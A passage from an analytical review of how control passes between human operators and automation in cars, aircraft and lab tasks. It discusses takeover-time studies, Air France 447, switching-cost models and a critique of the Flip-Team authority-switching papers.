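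Published averages also leave out some of the worst cases. In experiments with a possible collision, a driver who never reacts has no takeover time to include in the average. Zhang and colleagues found that conditions with a higher average usually also had a wider spread, with a correlation of 0.82, so the average does indicate something about slow drivers. But they warn that accidents may come from extreme cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep, and decline to recommend a safe time budget from their data. They report, though, that one earlier review judged anything under seven seconds too short for a fully distracted driver, and another considered ten seconds adequate.

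### Settling into stable control

Schwarz, in a paper on the timing of takeover requests, cites data suggesting that drivers of a highly automated car may need about 15 seconds to take back control and up to 40 seconds to steady the car completely. At 70 miles per hour, a car travels about 1.25 kilometres in 40 seconds. If these figures are right, the average first action, at 2.72 seconds, comes less than a tenth of the way through the process. The comparison is loose because the figures come from different experiments and Schwarz's are second-hand. But even if the car steadied in half the time, much more of the process would come after the first action than before it.

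Measuring this period requires a baseline, because nobody steers perfectly. *Control Transitions in Highly Automated Driving* (Eriksson, 2017) compares drivers' lane position and steering movements after a takeover with those in manual driving, and tracks the difference over time. This method can detect when a driver responds promptly but then wanders in the lane, which takeover time alone does not measure.

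A fast response can be a bad sign. In several experiments that Zhang and colleagues reviewed, drivers reacted quickly but hazardously, with severe braking or steering, when time was short or mental workload was high. *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, links shorter takeover times to harder braking and swerving, less steady lane keeping and a moderate increase in crashes. This doesn't prove that acting quickly causes crashes, since an emergency produces both a quick response and a higher risk. But a car maker can't demonstrate safety by reporting a low average takeover time.

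In both reviews, an alert shortened the response and a longer time budget lengthened it. In the review of 51 studies, heavier traffic shortened takeover times and urgent requests lengthened them, but Zhang and colleagues found the opposite for both. Their estimate for traffic is stronger evidence of cause because it includes comparisons within single experiments, where other conditions stayed the same. Comparisons between experiments can reflect other differences, such as road type or the drivers' task.

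### Flight 447 after the first action

The copilot of Air France flight 447 was pulling the nose up within seconds of the autopilot disconnecting, which is a quick takeover by the measure driving researchers use most, the time to the first action. But pulling up made the situation worse, and the crew never completed the later stages of the takeover. The left-hand speed display was working again within half a minute, yet the crew still had not recognised the stall when the aircraft hit the sea.

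The return of control was also abrupt in a way that matters for the cost integral. The autopilot disconnected just as the crew learned of the problem, so they had to fly the aircraft while working out what had happened.

The recorders show the timing, the control inputs, the change of control mode, the stall warning and what the crew said, but not what anyone thought. The BEA therefore had to infer that the crew never identified the stall, and the inference is strong because the crew's actions and words both support it. The BEA also attributed the excessive control inputs to startle and emotional shock. That is harder to check because it is a judgement about a mental state, and the same inputs could also come from a lack of practice in flying by hand at that altitude.

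Commentators outside the investigation have gone further. Code7700 suggests that the crew thought the aircraft could not stall, and Eriksson's thesis uses linguistics to draw a lesson from the accident about how automated cars should communicate with their drivers. Both readings may be useful to designers, but neither is a recorded fact. The accident shows that a crew can complete the visible part of a takeover in seconds and never complete the rest, but one accident doesn't show how often abrupt returns of control fail.

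### What makes a return more expensive

Zhang and colleagues estimated the effect of several conditions by comparing groups within the same experiment. The table gives the change in the average takeover time.

| Condition | Change in seconds |
|---|---|
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 |
| Eyes closed before the takeover* | +1.19 |
| Other traffic present* | +0.49 |
| Hands-free visual task | +0.29 |
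| Driver could anticipate the request* | −0.54 |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 |

*Five or fewer studies.

A competing task delays the takeover most when the driver is holding something. Using a handheld device added more than a second, while looking at a fixed screen added about a third of a second. Related work by Zhang suggests that this is because moving the arms back to the wheel takes longer than perceiving and processing the request. Zhang and colleagues conclude that drivers should not be allowed handheld tasks if an urgent takeover is possible.

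*Modeling take-over performance in level 3 conditionally automated vehicles* (2018) appears to contradict this. In its regression models, built from 753 simulator takeovers and tested on another 729, the competing task had only a minor effect, while time budget, traffic and repetition had much stronger effects. But in all the experiments behind the models, two crashed vehicles blocked the lane, so the result may not apply to less obvious hazards, such as curves. In *Tunneled In* (2017), 30 people played a game on a tablet until the automation stopped abruptly 2, 5 or 8 seconds before a bend, and the researchers concluded that drivers with an active task need more time to take over.

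Practice also has a large effect, and it makes the published averages optimistic. Drivers were one second faster at their second takeover than at their first, and 92 of the 129 experiments tested the same people in several conditions. Someone whose car has driven reliably for months is more like a driver facing a first takeover than a tenth. Google's professional test drivers are at the other extreme. They responded to failures in 0.84 seconds on average over 272 events on public roads, according to a Google report cited by Eriksson and colleagues. These drivers were paid to expect failures, so their times are a poor guide to how quickly ordinary owners would respond.

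There is much less evidence about long periods without control. Zhang and colleagues could not analyse how long the car had been driving itself, or how drowsy the driver was, because many studies did not report them. Louw's thesis studied the problem more directly, with experiments that took drivers progressively further out of the control loop, but only for short periods. The claim that hours of monitoring make a takeover much worse therefore rests more on accidents and on arguments such as Bainbridge's than on controlled comparisons of short and long drives.

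### Automating decisions or actions

The cost of returning control to a human may also depend on which function the machine was performing. Someone who takes over a manual action, such as clicking a button, may already understand the situation, but someone who takes over a decision has to reconstruct the reasons for it. *Workload-Matched Adaptive Automation Support of Air Traffic Controller Information Processing Stages* (Kaber, Prinzel and colleagues, 2002) reports an experiment for NASA that tested this idea.

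Forty students played a simplified air traffic control game. They searched a radar screen through a small movable window, contacted each aircraft and cleared it to land before it reached the airport or collided with another. They also watched a gauge and corrected it when it left its safe range. Four groups of eight each had automation for one function:

- For gathering information, the computer moved the search window.
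- For analysis, it displayed a table of the aircraft with their speeds and possible collisions.
- For decisions, it ranked the aircraft by priority.
- For action, it issued the landing clearance after the student had made contact, which saved a step.

A fifth group always worked manually. For the other four, automation switched on when a student's gauge score fell one standard deviation below their average during practice, and off when it rose one standard deviation above it. The students had no warning of either switch.

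Kaber and colleagues conclude that people adapt better to this kind of switching when the machine gathers information or carries out actions than when it analyses or decides. Their results only partly support this. While automation was on, students did better on the gauge when the computer searched or issued clearances than when it provided the analysis table, but the table may have given them something else to look at. In the manual minutes, which show how people perform once they have control back, it made no significant difference overall which function had been automated. In the second of two 20-minute trials, the students with automated action performed best after control returned to them, but in a separate analysis of that trial, the significant difference Kaber and colleagues report is between these students and the group that never had automation.

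The manual minutes show little sign that returning control hurt performance. Students who had just lost automation generally cleared a larger share of aircraft than those who had always worked manually, except in the first trial of the group with automated decisions. But the switching rule helped them, because it returned control only when a student was doing well on the gauge, which suggests that they had capacity to spare. A forced return can come when the operator is already overloaded.

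A later experiment also suggests a benefit from keeping people involved in the decision. Hancock (2013), in *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance*, had 12 professional pilots fly a simulator while a computer found and identified targets. In one condition the computer also fired the weapon, and in another the pilot did. The pilots responded faster to warning lights and gauges when they controlled the weapon, even though they had more to do. The experiment measured performance while the automation was running, not the cost of returning control to the pilot. But a pilot who is checking targets before firing has less to catch up on if the computer stops.

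### An experiment that found no cost

*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (1991) provides the strongest evidence against a large drop in performance when people return to manual control. Parasuraman, Hilburn and colleagues expected a drop but found none.

The 24 participants, mostly students and none of them pilots, did three tasks on one screen. They kept a drifting symbol centred with a joystick, watched four engine gauges for malfunctions and pumped fuel between tanks to keep two of them at the right level. Each 30-minute session had ten minutes of manual control, ten minutes with one task automated and ten more minutes of manual control. Everyone completed four sessions over two days. A control group did an unrelated reaction-time task in the middle ten minutes instead of having automation.

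The table compares the two manual periods. For every measure except malfunctions detected, a lower number is better.

| Measure | Before automation | After automation |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking error | 135.39 | 127.85 |
| Response time to malfunctions (seconds) | 3.79 | 3.47 |
| Malfunctions detected | 86.20% | 83.07% |
| Fuel error | 464.44 | 442.85 |

None of these differences was statistically significant, and in three of the four, performance was better after automation. This challenges the view that returning control to a human always harms performance. Parasuraman and colleagues point out that earlier studies of fixed automation tended to find losses in tracking and other motor tasks, but their own participants returned to manual tracking without a measurable loss.

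Part of the explanation may be how they measured performance. They averaged the scores over ten minutes, which can hide a brief disturbance. If someone's tracking error doubled for the first 40 seconds after the return and was normal after that, the ten-minute average would rise by only

$$\frac{40}{600} \approx 6.7\%.$$

Participants had also had more practice by the second manual period. Performance improved across sessions, so a similar improvement within a session could have offset a small loss in performance. The control group could have helped separate the two effects, but Parasuraman and colleagues thought a further comparison was unnecessary after finding no loss. The gauges were an even less sensitive test of the first moments of restored manual control, because each ten-minute period contained only four malfunctions, 90 to 320 seconds apart.

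People still need time to respond when control switches often. The motorway drivers in the Tesla were asked to give up or resume control every 30 to 45 seconds, and still took a median of about three seconds to take over. But three seconds is only 0.5% of a ten-minute period, so a delay of that size could easily be consistent with the 1991 result.

The conditions of the experiment probably also made the true cost small. Ten minutes is too short for much skill to fade. Participants could still see the automated task and had to count small irregularities in it. They reported about 40% of these, so they had not stopped paying attention. The symbol's position, the gauge readings and the fuel levels were all on the screen, so a person could see most of what they needed to know at a glance. Participants got control back on a fixed schedule, at times when nothing had gone wrong.

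The experiment did not vary these conditions separately, so it can't show which of them mattered most. The paper suggests that loss of skill and understanding is more likely with long cycles, which the experiment did not test. Two decades later, Hancock still called the difficulty of handovers the problem with cycling between manual and automatic control as a long-term strategy, though he thought it might work if the transitions could be made completely smooth. The 1991 result gives designers reason to expect that operators can take back control easily when they have been away for minutes, can see the whole state of a simple task and know when control is coming back. It does not support the same expectation for an unexpected failure after hours of automatic flight.

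## Why raising and lowering automation have different costs

Drivers respond about as quickly to a prompt to switch automation on as to a prompt to take over. If lowering automation still costs more than raising it, the reason must be how ready each party is when it receives control. The argument for a difference goes like this:

1. A machine stays ready to take control while it is idle.
2. A person becomes less ready while the machine is in control.
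3. Control tends to come back to the person at the hardest moments.
4. Therefore lowering automation costs more than raising it.

The conclusion that returning control to a person costs more than engaging automation doesn't depend on all three premises. If people lose readiness and machines don't, the return costs more even in routine conditions. If people stayed fully ready, taking over in an emergency could still cost more than engaging the autopilot in level cruise. But each premise holds only under certain conditions, which determine how big the difference is.

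### Whether an idle machine is ready

A computer doesn't get bored or forget a procedure, and it can keep testing the models its idle controllers are based on, as Hespanha, Liberzon and Morse's switching systems do.

An idle machine still needs good data before it can take over again. The autopilot on flight 447 disconnected when the airspeed readings went wrong, and it would not have been ready to fly on those readings however long it had been off. A controller that corrects for accumulated error may also keep adding up errors while it is idle and cannot reduce them, then act on the whole sum when it is switched on. Engineers call this windup and have to design the controller to prevent it.

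Someone also has to set up the automation, for example by entering a new route, and this work can come at a bad time. The aviation researcher Earl Wiener wrote in 1988 that some computerized cockpits use automation that "creates bottlenecks where pilots are least able to deal with them", when workload is high (quoted in a 2013 presentation at GSAW, a workshop on spacecraft ground systems). An aid that takes over a task may therefore not be worth using. Kirlik (1993) modelled how a well-adapted operator would use such an aid and concluded that its value depends on both the operator's other tasks and the aid's design.

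Raising automation can burden the person even when the machine needs no setup. *On the Process of Automation Transition in Multitask Human-Machine System* (Hancock, 2007) reports an experiment in which 32 experienced pilots felt more fatigue when the system started the automation itself.

Raising automation takes work, but people can often do much of it in advance. A crew can program the route at the gate, and the program will still be there three hours later. They can't prepare their awareness of the situation this way, because what they learn at the gate about traffic and weather is soon out of date. This is a better reason to expect a difference between raising and lowering automation than the idea that machines are always ready.

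### Whether human readiness fades

Bainbridge's argument and the accident record suggest that people become less ready during long periods of automation, but experiments with short periods have found little or no loss. The 1991 experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues found none after ten minutes. In Hancock's 2013 study of automated targeting, pilots alternated between three manual trials of four minutes and two automated ones of six minutes. Their flying and their responses to warning lights and gauges were no worse in the later manual trials than in the first.

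This is weak evidence about returning control of an aircraft, because the pilots steered throughout and only the targeting switched between them and the computer. They also had a reason to keep watching the computer, since the instructions told them they would have to report how many targets it had destroyed correctly. They missed only one of the mistakes it was programmed to make.

The pilots responded more slowly when the computer also fired the weapon, taking 3.81 seconds rather than 3.28. Hancock attributes this to where they were looking. With full automation, they had to keep their eyes near the centre of the display to check what the computer was doing, and the lights and gauges were off to one side. On this explanation, the delay comes from supervising a machine and could appear in the first minute, so it doesn't necessarily support the premise.

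The premise is therefore most likely to hold after long absences, or when people have turned their attention to something else. Time alone is a poor measure of readiness, since a driver who has watched the road for an hour may be more ready than one who picked up a phone ten seconds ago.

### Whether control comes back at the hardest moments

When automation returns control to a person because it has reached its limits, it almost inevitably does so at a bad time. Designers build automation for ordinary conditions, so the conditions it can't handle are mostly unusual ones, as on Air France flight 447.

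Planned handovers are more common in cars, and a driver can choose a quiet stretch of road for them. Accident reports give a misleading picture of handovers because nobody investigates the thousands that go smoothly.

The average cost of a return may therefore be low even if a few returns cost a lot. If nine returns in ten are planned and cost 3 units each, and the tenth is forced and costs 60, the average is 8.7 units, and forced returns account for about 69% of the total. Avoiding a few forced returns would reduce the total more than making planned returns a little smoother.

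### A model with two costs

As an invented example, suppose raising automation costs 2 units and lowering it costs 12. The cost could be measured as extra lane error added up over time, so that one unit is one metre of extra error lasting one second.

Let the new mode be better than the old one by $b$ units a second, and let this last for $T$ seconds. A switch that costs $c$ pays for itself if

$$bT > c, \qquad \text{or} \qquad b > \frac{c}{T}.$$

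The table gives the smallest advantage, in units per second, that justifies a switch.

| How long the new mode lasts | Raise only (cost 2) | Lower only (cost 12) | Raise, then lower again (cost 14) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 0.4 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| 20 seconds | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 60 seconds | 0.03 | 0.2 | 0.23 |

The last column matters whenever the human will need control back, because the decision to raise automation must then include the cost of lowering it again. Suppose that automation would be better by 0.3 units a second for the next 20 seconds, after which the human must take over. Raising automation brings 6 units of benefit for 2 units of cost, a gain of 4. Lowering it again costs another 12, so the net result is a loss of 8.

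A switching rule based only on each switch's own cost can also leave the system in automation for too long. With a 20-second horizon, the rule raises automation when the machine is better by more than 0.1 units a second, but lowers it only when the human is better by more than 0.6. If the advantage alternates between 0.3 for the machine and 0.3 for the human, the system will switch to automation once and stay there, even though the human would do better half the time.

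Over a long period, it hardly matters that a switch in one direction costs 2 and a switch in the other costs 12. A system with two levels has to lower automation before it can raise it again, so the number of switches in each direction can differ by at most one, and each pair costs 14. The total would be almost the same if each switch cost 7. A temporary return to manual control also costs 14, because the machine has to take over again afterwards. In this model, the difference between the two costs matters mainly for switches that are never reversed, such as handing the aircraft to an automatic landing system.

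The difference between raising and lowering automation also affects when operators bear the cost. A cost of 12 units all at once may be more than an operator can absorb in an emergency, even if the average over the day is small. Adding up costs hides this. A car that drifts half a metre ten times may stay in its lane every time, while a car that drifts five metres once will leave its lane, even though the total drift is the same.

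### When conditions change quickly

The shorter the time in the new mode, the larger its advantage must be to justify switching, so fast-changing conditions favour staying in the current mode. Suppose the machine is better by one unit a second for ten seconds, then the human is better by the same amount for ten seconds, and so on for a minute. Following every change means raising automation three times and lowering it three times, at a total cost of 42 units. The benefit over leaving the human in control throughout is only 30 units, so it is better not to switch at all. If each period lasts 20 seconds and the episode lasts two minutes, the cost is still 42 but the benefit is 60. The cost and benefit are equal when each period lasts 14 seconds.

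Avoiding a switch can mean leaving the machine in control. If the machine is better on average, this may be the best policy even during brief periods when the human would do better, as long as the machine can handle them safely.

The constant cost of 12 is not quite consistent with the premise that human readiness fades. If it fades, someone who gave up control five seconds ago should be able to resume it more cheaply than someone who gave it up an hour ago. Suppose instead that a return costs 4 units plus 0.1 for every second away. Raising automation for $T$ seconds and then lowering it again requires an advantage of more than

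$$\frac{2 + 4 + 0.1T}{T} = \frac{6}{T} + 0.1$$

units a second. At 20 seconds this is 0.4, against 0.7 in the table. But however long the automation runs, its advantage must be more than 0.1 units a second, the rate at which the human is losing readiness, for as long as that loss continues.

Planning when the operator takes back control may be an easier way to make a short period of automation worthwhile than improving the automation. If the operator can take over in a quiet period at a cost of 3 units, the two switches together cost 5 units, and 20 seconds of automation needs an advantage of only 0.25 units a second to break even.

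### Switching costs as a source of hysteresis

Switching costs justify hysteresis even when the measurements contain no noise. In the 20-second example, the rule that counts the cost of each switch separately keeps the current level whenever the machine's advantage is between −0.6 and 0.1. The width of this gap, 0.7, is the cost of a pair of switches divided by the time. The gap needed to prevent chattering depends instead on the noise, so a designer with a noisy trigger and high switching costs has to allow for both.

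This gives another reason for a minimum stay in each mode, separate from the stability of the machine. If automation is better by 0.5 units a second and a pair of switches costs 14 units, the automation has to run for at least 28 seconds to be worthwhile. This minimum applies to the forecast used to decide whether to switch. Once the system has switched, that cost can't be recovered, and it may be better to switch back early if conditions turn out worse than expected.

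### The Flip-Team model

*Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) presents a model called Flip-Team that calculates such thresholds from the costs. At each time step, either the human or the machine is in control, and each can act to transfer control or stay idle.

If the machine is in control, the outcome depends on who acts:

- If both act, the human gets control. This is an agreed handover.
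- If only the human acts, the human gets control with probability $p$. This is an override.
- If the human stays idle, the machine keeps control.

If the human is in control, the machine takes control only when both act. Acting costs $h$ for the human and $a$ for the machine, whether or not control switches. The human's cost represents things like the effort of switching attention. The human and the machine share the objective of minimizing a total that includes these costs and the cost of controlling the system badly.

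Let $V_A$ be the expected future cost if the machine has control next, and $V_H$ the expected future cost if the human does. The advantage of human control is then $D = V_A - V_H$. When the machine is in control, the four possible combinations have these costs, compared with both staying idle:

| | Machine idle | Machine acts |
|---|---|---|
| Human idle | $0$ | $a$ |
| Human acts | $h - pD$ | $h + a - D$ |

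The thresholds follow directly. An override beats waiting when its cost is below zero:

$$h - pD < 0 \iff D > \frac{h}{p}.$$

An agreed handover beats waiting when

$$h + a - D < 0 \iff D > h + a.$$

And an agreed handover beats an override when

$$h + a - D < h - pD \iff D > \frac{a}{1-p}.$$

The human incurs $h$ for an override even if it fails, so a low $p$ raises the first threshold. With $h = 0.3$ and $a = 0.2$, the threshold above which an override is better than waiting is 0.43 if $p$ is 0.7 and 1.0 if $p$ is 0.3. The threshold for an agreed handover is 0.5 in both cases.

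The three thresholds are equal when $p = h/(h+a)$, which here is 0.6. Above that value, the best choice changes from waiting to overriding to an agreed handover as $D$ grows. Below it, an override is never the best choice, because whenever $D$ is large enough for an override to beat waiting, an agreed handover is even better.

The values $V_A$ and $V_H$ are calculated backwards from the end of the task. $V_A$ therefore already includes the cost of any later return to human control, so the model accounts for more than the next switch.

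The model also produces hysteresis. An agreed handover costs $h + a$ in either direction, so a human who has control should keep it until the machine's advantage exceeds 0.5. If every handover had to be agreed, control would not change hands while $D$ was between −0.5 and 0.5.

Flip-Team does not support the argument that lowering automation costs more. The agreed costs are the same in both directions, and a reliable override makes lowering easier than raising. With $p = 0.7$, the human should take control when its advantage reaches 0.43, but give it up only when the machine's advantage reaches 0.5. This follows from how the model assigns costs. The human incurs the same cost $h$ for receiving control as for releasing it, regardless of how long it has been without control. To represent fading readiness, the model would need a separate cost for receiving control and a record of how long the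 human had been without it.

*Flip-Team*, a companion paper by Banik and Hovakimyan (2026), includes a lane-keeping example in which acting costs the human twice as much as the machine. They attribute the difference to the attention a human takeover needs. However, the cost is an assumption in the example, and there too the human incurs it in both directions.

### A condition missing from the theorem

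Under the main theorem in both 2026 papers, the machine keeps control whenever $D$ is below $h/p$, but according to the cost table, waiting is best only if $D$ is also below $h+a$.

The two rules agree when $p$ is at least $h/(h+a)$, because $h/p$ is then the lower threshold. They can disagree when $p$ is smaller. For example, with $p = 0.3$, $D = 0.8$ and the same costs as before, waiting costs 0, an override costs $0.3 - 0.3 \times 0.8 = 0.06$, and an agreed handover costs $0.5 - 0.8 = -0.3$. The agreed handover is best, but under the theorem, the machine stays in control because $D$ is less than $h/p = 1.0$.

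The proof in the companion paper shows how this happens. It compares waiting with an override and with the machine acting alone, but never with both acting together. In the example, waiting is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side can do better by changing only its own choice, but the team can do better if both change at once. Banik and Hovakimyan (2025) warned in *Flip Co-op*, an earlier version of the work, that waiting might be a "non-admissible" equilibrium, meaning that another equilibrium may be better for both sides. The 2026 proof omits this warning and calls the policy optimal.

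The corrected rule adds the condition $D < h + a$ for keeping the machine in control, and selects the agreed handover when $D$ is above $h + a$ and $p$ is below $h/(h+a)$. The future costs also have to be recalculated with this rule, because each depends on later choices.

### What the override probability means

The meaning of $p$ differs between the papers. In the companion paper, it is the probability that an attempted override succeeds. An override might fail because of a slow interface, for example. In the main paper, $p$ is the probability that the human uses the power to override at all.

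The cost table fits the first meaning better. A person who tries and fails has still made the effort, so it makes sense to include $h$ every time, but $h$ should not apply to a person who never tries. If $h$ applied only when the human stepped in, the expected cost of an override would exceed that of waiting by $p(h - D)$, and an override would be worthwhile whenever $D > h$, regardless of $p$.

The distinction also matters when estimating $p$. Banik and Hovakimyan propose counting how often the human overrides the machine when it is in control and has not offered a handover. Someone who rarely intervenes but always succeeds would get a low estimate, so the model would underestimate how reliable their overrides are.

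### The simulations

The main paper tests the model on a simulated four-rotor drone (a quadrotor) that has to descend to a target height. The simulated human corrects errors faster than the machine, but at a higher cost. The parameters $h = 0.3$ and $a = 0.2$ set the switching costs, and the results are averages over 1,000 runs with different starting positions and speeds.

| Strategy | Total cost | Average switches | Time under human control |
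|---|---|---|---|
| Machine always in control | 45.6 | 0 | 0% |
| Human always in control | 43.2 | 0 | 100% |
| Human takes control when the error exceeds a threshold | 55.3 | 0.92 | 41% |
| Flip-Team | 40.5 | 1.8 | 56% |

Flip-Team costs about 6% less than leaving the human in control and 11% less than leaving the machine in control. Banik and Hovakimyan report savings of 35% and 47% in their conclusion, but these figures don't match their table.

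The simple threshold rule did worse than never switching. Banik and Hovakimyan suggest that it switched unnecessarily, but it switched only about half as often as Flip-Team, so poor timing seems a more likely explanation.

The companion paper's lane-keeping simulation showed a similar pattern. Its measure is an upper limit on the cost from any starting point of a given size. Flip-Team lowered this limit by almost 19% compared with constant machine control, but by only about 1% compared with constant human control. A rule with a fixed interval of ten steps did worse than leaving the human in control. Most of the benefit in that example came from using the better controller, and very little from switching.

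It is hard to tell how much the missing condition affected the quadrotor results. The simulation sets $p$ to 0.3 for the first nine steps, 0.7 for the next 13 and 0.4 for the last eight, so the theorem and the cost table could disagree in 17 of the 30 steps. Whether they do depends on $D$, which the paper doesn't report for each step. The reported policy also has the human trying to override throughout the early and middle phases. If those phases include the first nine steps, the policy contradicts the paper's result that an override cannot be the best choice when $p$ is below 0.6.

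The values of $p$ are invented too. Banik and Hovakimyan chose them to represent an operator whose attention rises during the descent and falls near the end, and they leave calibrating them on real operators to future work. The costs $h$ and $a$ do not come from measurements of people either.

The model also makes the cost of a transfer grow with the square of the error, so a takeover has a higher cost when the drone is far from its target. But the advantage of human control grows in the same proportion, so doubling the error never changes the decision. The model therefore cannot represent an operator who copes well with a small problem and badly with a large one.

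It also does not represent how long a person needs to take over. The quadrotor task lasts three seconds, about as long as a typical driver takes to first respond to a takeover request. The simulated human takes over within a tenth of a second and then controls the drone at full skill.

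## Who should start the switch

In the Flip-Team model, the human can override the machine, but the machine can take control only if the human agrees. This fits the principle of human-centred automation, which, in Inagaki's summary, requires the human to keep final authority over the automation. The opposing view is that people can't be relied on to ask for help when they need it. An operator who is falling behind may be too busy to notice, and a pilot who has lost consciousness can't hand over control.

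The two positions are more compatible than they seem, because whoever starts a switch need not have final authority over it. For example, a machine can take over a task while the operator keeps the authority to take it back immediately. The positions conflict when there is no time to reverse the switch, or when the operator and the machine keep undoing each other's actions. Most experiments have studied the easier question of who should start a switch when either party could.

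### Montgomery's two experiments

*Effects of Selected Task Performance Criteria at Initiating Adaptive Task Reallocations* (Montgomery, 2001) reports two experiments for NASA that compared several answers to the question of who should start the switch. In the first, 17 students did three tasks on one screen. Their main task was to keep the water in two reservoirs between an upper and a lower limit. They also had to reset any of four gauges that rose too high, and click on a bar when it turned red. The computer could take over only the gauge task.

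The students tried five switching methods. In one, they started every switch themselves. In the other four, the computer took over the gauges when performance dropped, and a tone and a label on the screen announced the change. In two of these four, the student had to take the gauges back, and in the other two the computer returned them once performance recovered. Within each pair, one method measured performance by the reservoirs alone, and the other also counted gauge errors and slow clicks.

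The table averages over these two versions. A mode error here means pressing a gauge key while the computer was handling the gauges, and an update is one refresh of the screen.

| Who started the switches | Updates with the gauges automated | Gauge events caught | Mode errors per 100 automated updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student, both ways | 18.7 | 86% | 1.4 |
| Computer to automation, student back | 52.9 | 93% | 6.1 |
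| Computer, both ways | 30.1 | 87% | 9.4 |

Montgomery concludes that the system performed best when the computer used the broader measure of performance to decide when to start the automation and the student ended it. This is true of the secondary tasks, where students using this method caught 95% of gauge events. But no method improved control of the reservoirs, and this one earned the fewest points, averaging 1,367, compared with 1,714 when students started every switch. Most of that gap comes from the scoring, which gave students points for gauges they reset themselves but none for those the computer reset. When Montgomery added estimated points for the computer's resets, the averages were almost identical (1,869 and 1,872).

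The better results on the secondary tasks also depended on heavy use of automation. The gauges stayed under computer control about 75% longer when students had to take them back themselves than when the computer controlled the return.

The last two rows of the table differ only in who started the return of control, since the computer started the automation in both. The rate of mode errors was about 50% higher when the computer also started the return. But the total number of errors hardly changed, because the computer handled the gauges for less time when it controlled both switches. Multiplying the averages gives roughly three mode errors per session for either method, compared with about 0.3 when students started every switch.

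Montgomery thought the students more likely lost track because the computer told them about each change instead of involving them in it than because frequent switching confused them. Some of the errors may also have been late key presses. A student who is already reaching for a gauge key when the computer takes over will make a mode error, even if they notice the change a moment later. This is less likely when the student starts the switch, because they have already decided to stop.

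The second experiment, with 18 students, tested a compromise. A tone signaled when to switch, in either direction, and the student then pressed the key. If the student ignored the tone and performance still warranted a switch, the mode label changed from white to blue, and then to green, yellow and red. Montgomery compared this method with one in which the computer switched to automation and the student switched back.

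The rates of mode errors no longer differed significantly between the two methods. Montgomery takes this as a sign that involving the students removed the extra errors that occurred when the computer controlled both switches. The evidence is indirect because the second experiment had no condition in which the computer made both switches. The lack of a significant difference also doesn't rule out a real one. The tone reduced the use of automation from 63 updates to 39, but students also caught fewer gauge events, just under 90% instead of 95%.

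This experiment also compared two triggers. One called for automation as soon as performance passed a limit, and the other only after performance had continued to decline for two updates in a row, which is a form of persistence requirement. With the slower trigger, students scored 1,577 points instead of 1,377, used automation for 45 updates instead of 57, and caught 91.5% of gauge events instead of 93.1%. The difference in points was no longer significant once Montgomery credited the computer's resets, so the slower trigger's main advantage is similar results with less automation.

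### The cost of deciding when to ask for help

Montgomery's methods differed both in how much automation people received and in who started it. Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues, in *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, separated these two factors with a *yoked* design. Each participant who controlled the automation had a partner who received the same switches at the same times but could not control them.

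In the experiment on user control, 36 students kept a moving circle centred with a joystick, managed fuel levels and watched for failures in an automatic warning system. Half of them could press the space bar to automate the joystick task for ten seconds before it returned to manual control. These students managed fuel worse than their yoked partners, with an average error score of 183 against 128. They also rated their workload higher, at 73 against 61 on a 100-point scale.

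Bailey and colleagues attribute this to an extra task. Students with the space bar had to monitor their own performance and decide whether they needed help, while their partners only had to do the work. Having the option seems to have been demanding even for people who rarely used it, since most had the automation on only about 7% of the time.

Students who used the automation more often also did worse at the joystick task and reported a higher workload. Bailey and colleagues suggest that switching distracted them. But the students chose how often to switch, and those who were struggling would have used the automation more anyway. The comparison with yoked partners is better evidence that having control over the automation was itself a burden.

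The other experiment used the same tasks, but the computer switched the joystick task according to the participant's brain activity, measured by electrodes on the scalp. These participants did no better on any of the three tasks than yoked partners, whose own brain activity had no effect on the switching. This suggests that well-timed help was not the main benefit. The one sign of a benefit was in remembering the readings on the surrounding dials. Among the yoked partners, people with complacent attitudes to automation remembered fewer readings than the others, but there was no such gap among participants whose own brain activity controlled the switches.

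Participants in the brain-activity group reported less workload than those with the space bar (59 against 73), although the two groups' performance did not differ significantly. Since the timing of the switches had made little difference to performance, the lower workload may have come mostly from not having to decide when to switch.

These results apply only to raising automation, because manual control returned automatically after ten seconds. Anyone who wanted a longer break had to keep asking for it, and Bailey and colleagues accept that ten seconds may have been the wrong length. They did not measure mode errors, which were rarest in Montgomery's experiment when students started the switches. Starting a switch can therefore take attention but also make it easier to remember which mode the system is in.

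### Asking the operator to confirm

A machine can determine when a switch is needed and leave the last step to a person, as with Montgomery's tone. Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, tested this arrangement with 24 US Army aviators. Each aviator completed four ten-minute sessions on a desktop program with four tasks: responding to lights, setting radios, tracking a target and managing fuel.

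In the voluntary sessions, the program suggested switches by colouring a button red when the aviator should hand over a task and green when they should take one back, and the aviator decided what to do. In the forced sessions, the program made both kinds of switch, and the aviator couldn't start or refuse one. Because control over raising and lowering automation changed together, the experiment can't show which direction was responsible for a result.

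The researchers also varied the display. In half the sessions, a panel showed the estimated workload and the switching thresholds, and let the aviator adjust some of the system's decision rules. In the other half, they hid the panel and left only the automation buttons visible.

The researchers had modelled the demands of all 192 combinations of tasks in advance. The program looked up the estimate for the combination on the screen and did not measure anyone's workload. It could also read from its script what was coming in the next five seconds.

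To test situation awareness, the program froze at intervals and presented questions. The first three rows below show the average scores on these questions, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Measure | Panel hidden, forced | Panel hidden, voluntary | Panel shown, forced | Panel shown, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceiving the current state | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Comprehending it | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
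| Anticipating what comes next | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Self-rated workload (0 to 100) | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Gaze time on the fuel task while automated (%) | 18.0 | 12.4 | 33.3 | 13.6 |

Voluntary switching greatly improved overall situation awareness (η² = 0.58). The effect size η² runs from 0 to 1 and is the share of the relevant variation that an effect accounts for. The gain was mainly in comprehension (η² = 0.63), but perception was worse with voluntary switching (η² = 0.27).

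One comprehension question was about which tasks the program had automated during the previous round. People who had approved those switches would probably find it easier to answer, even if they understood the rest of the situation no better. The result may therefore partly reflect how well people remembered the switches. Remembering them is still useful because it makes an operator less likely to make a mode error, and the result agrees with Montgomery's finding that students made the fewest mode errors when they started the switches.

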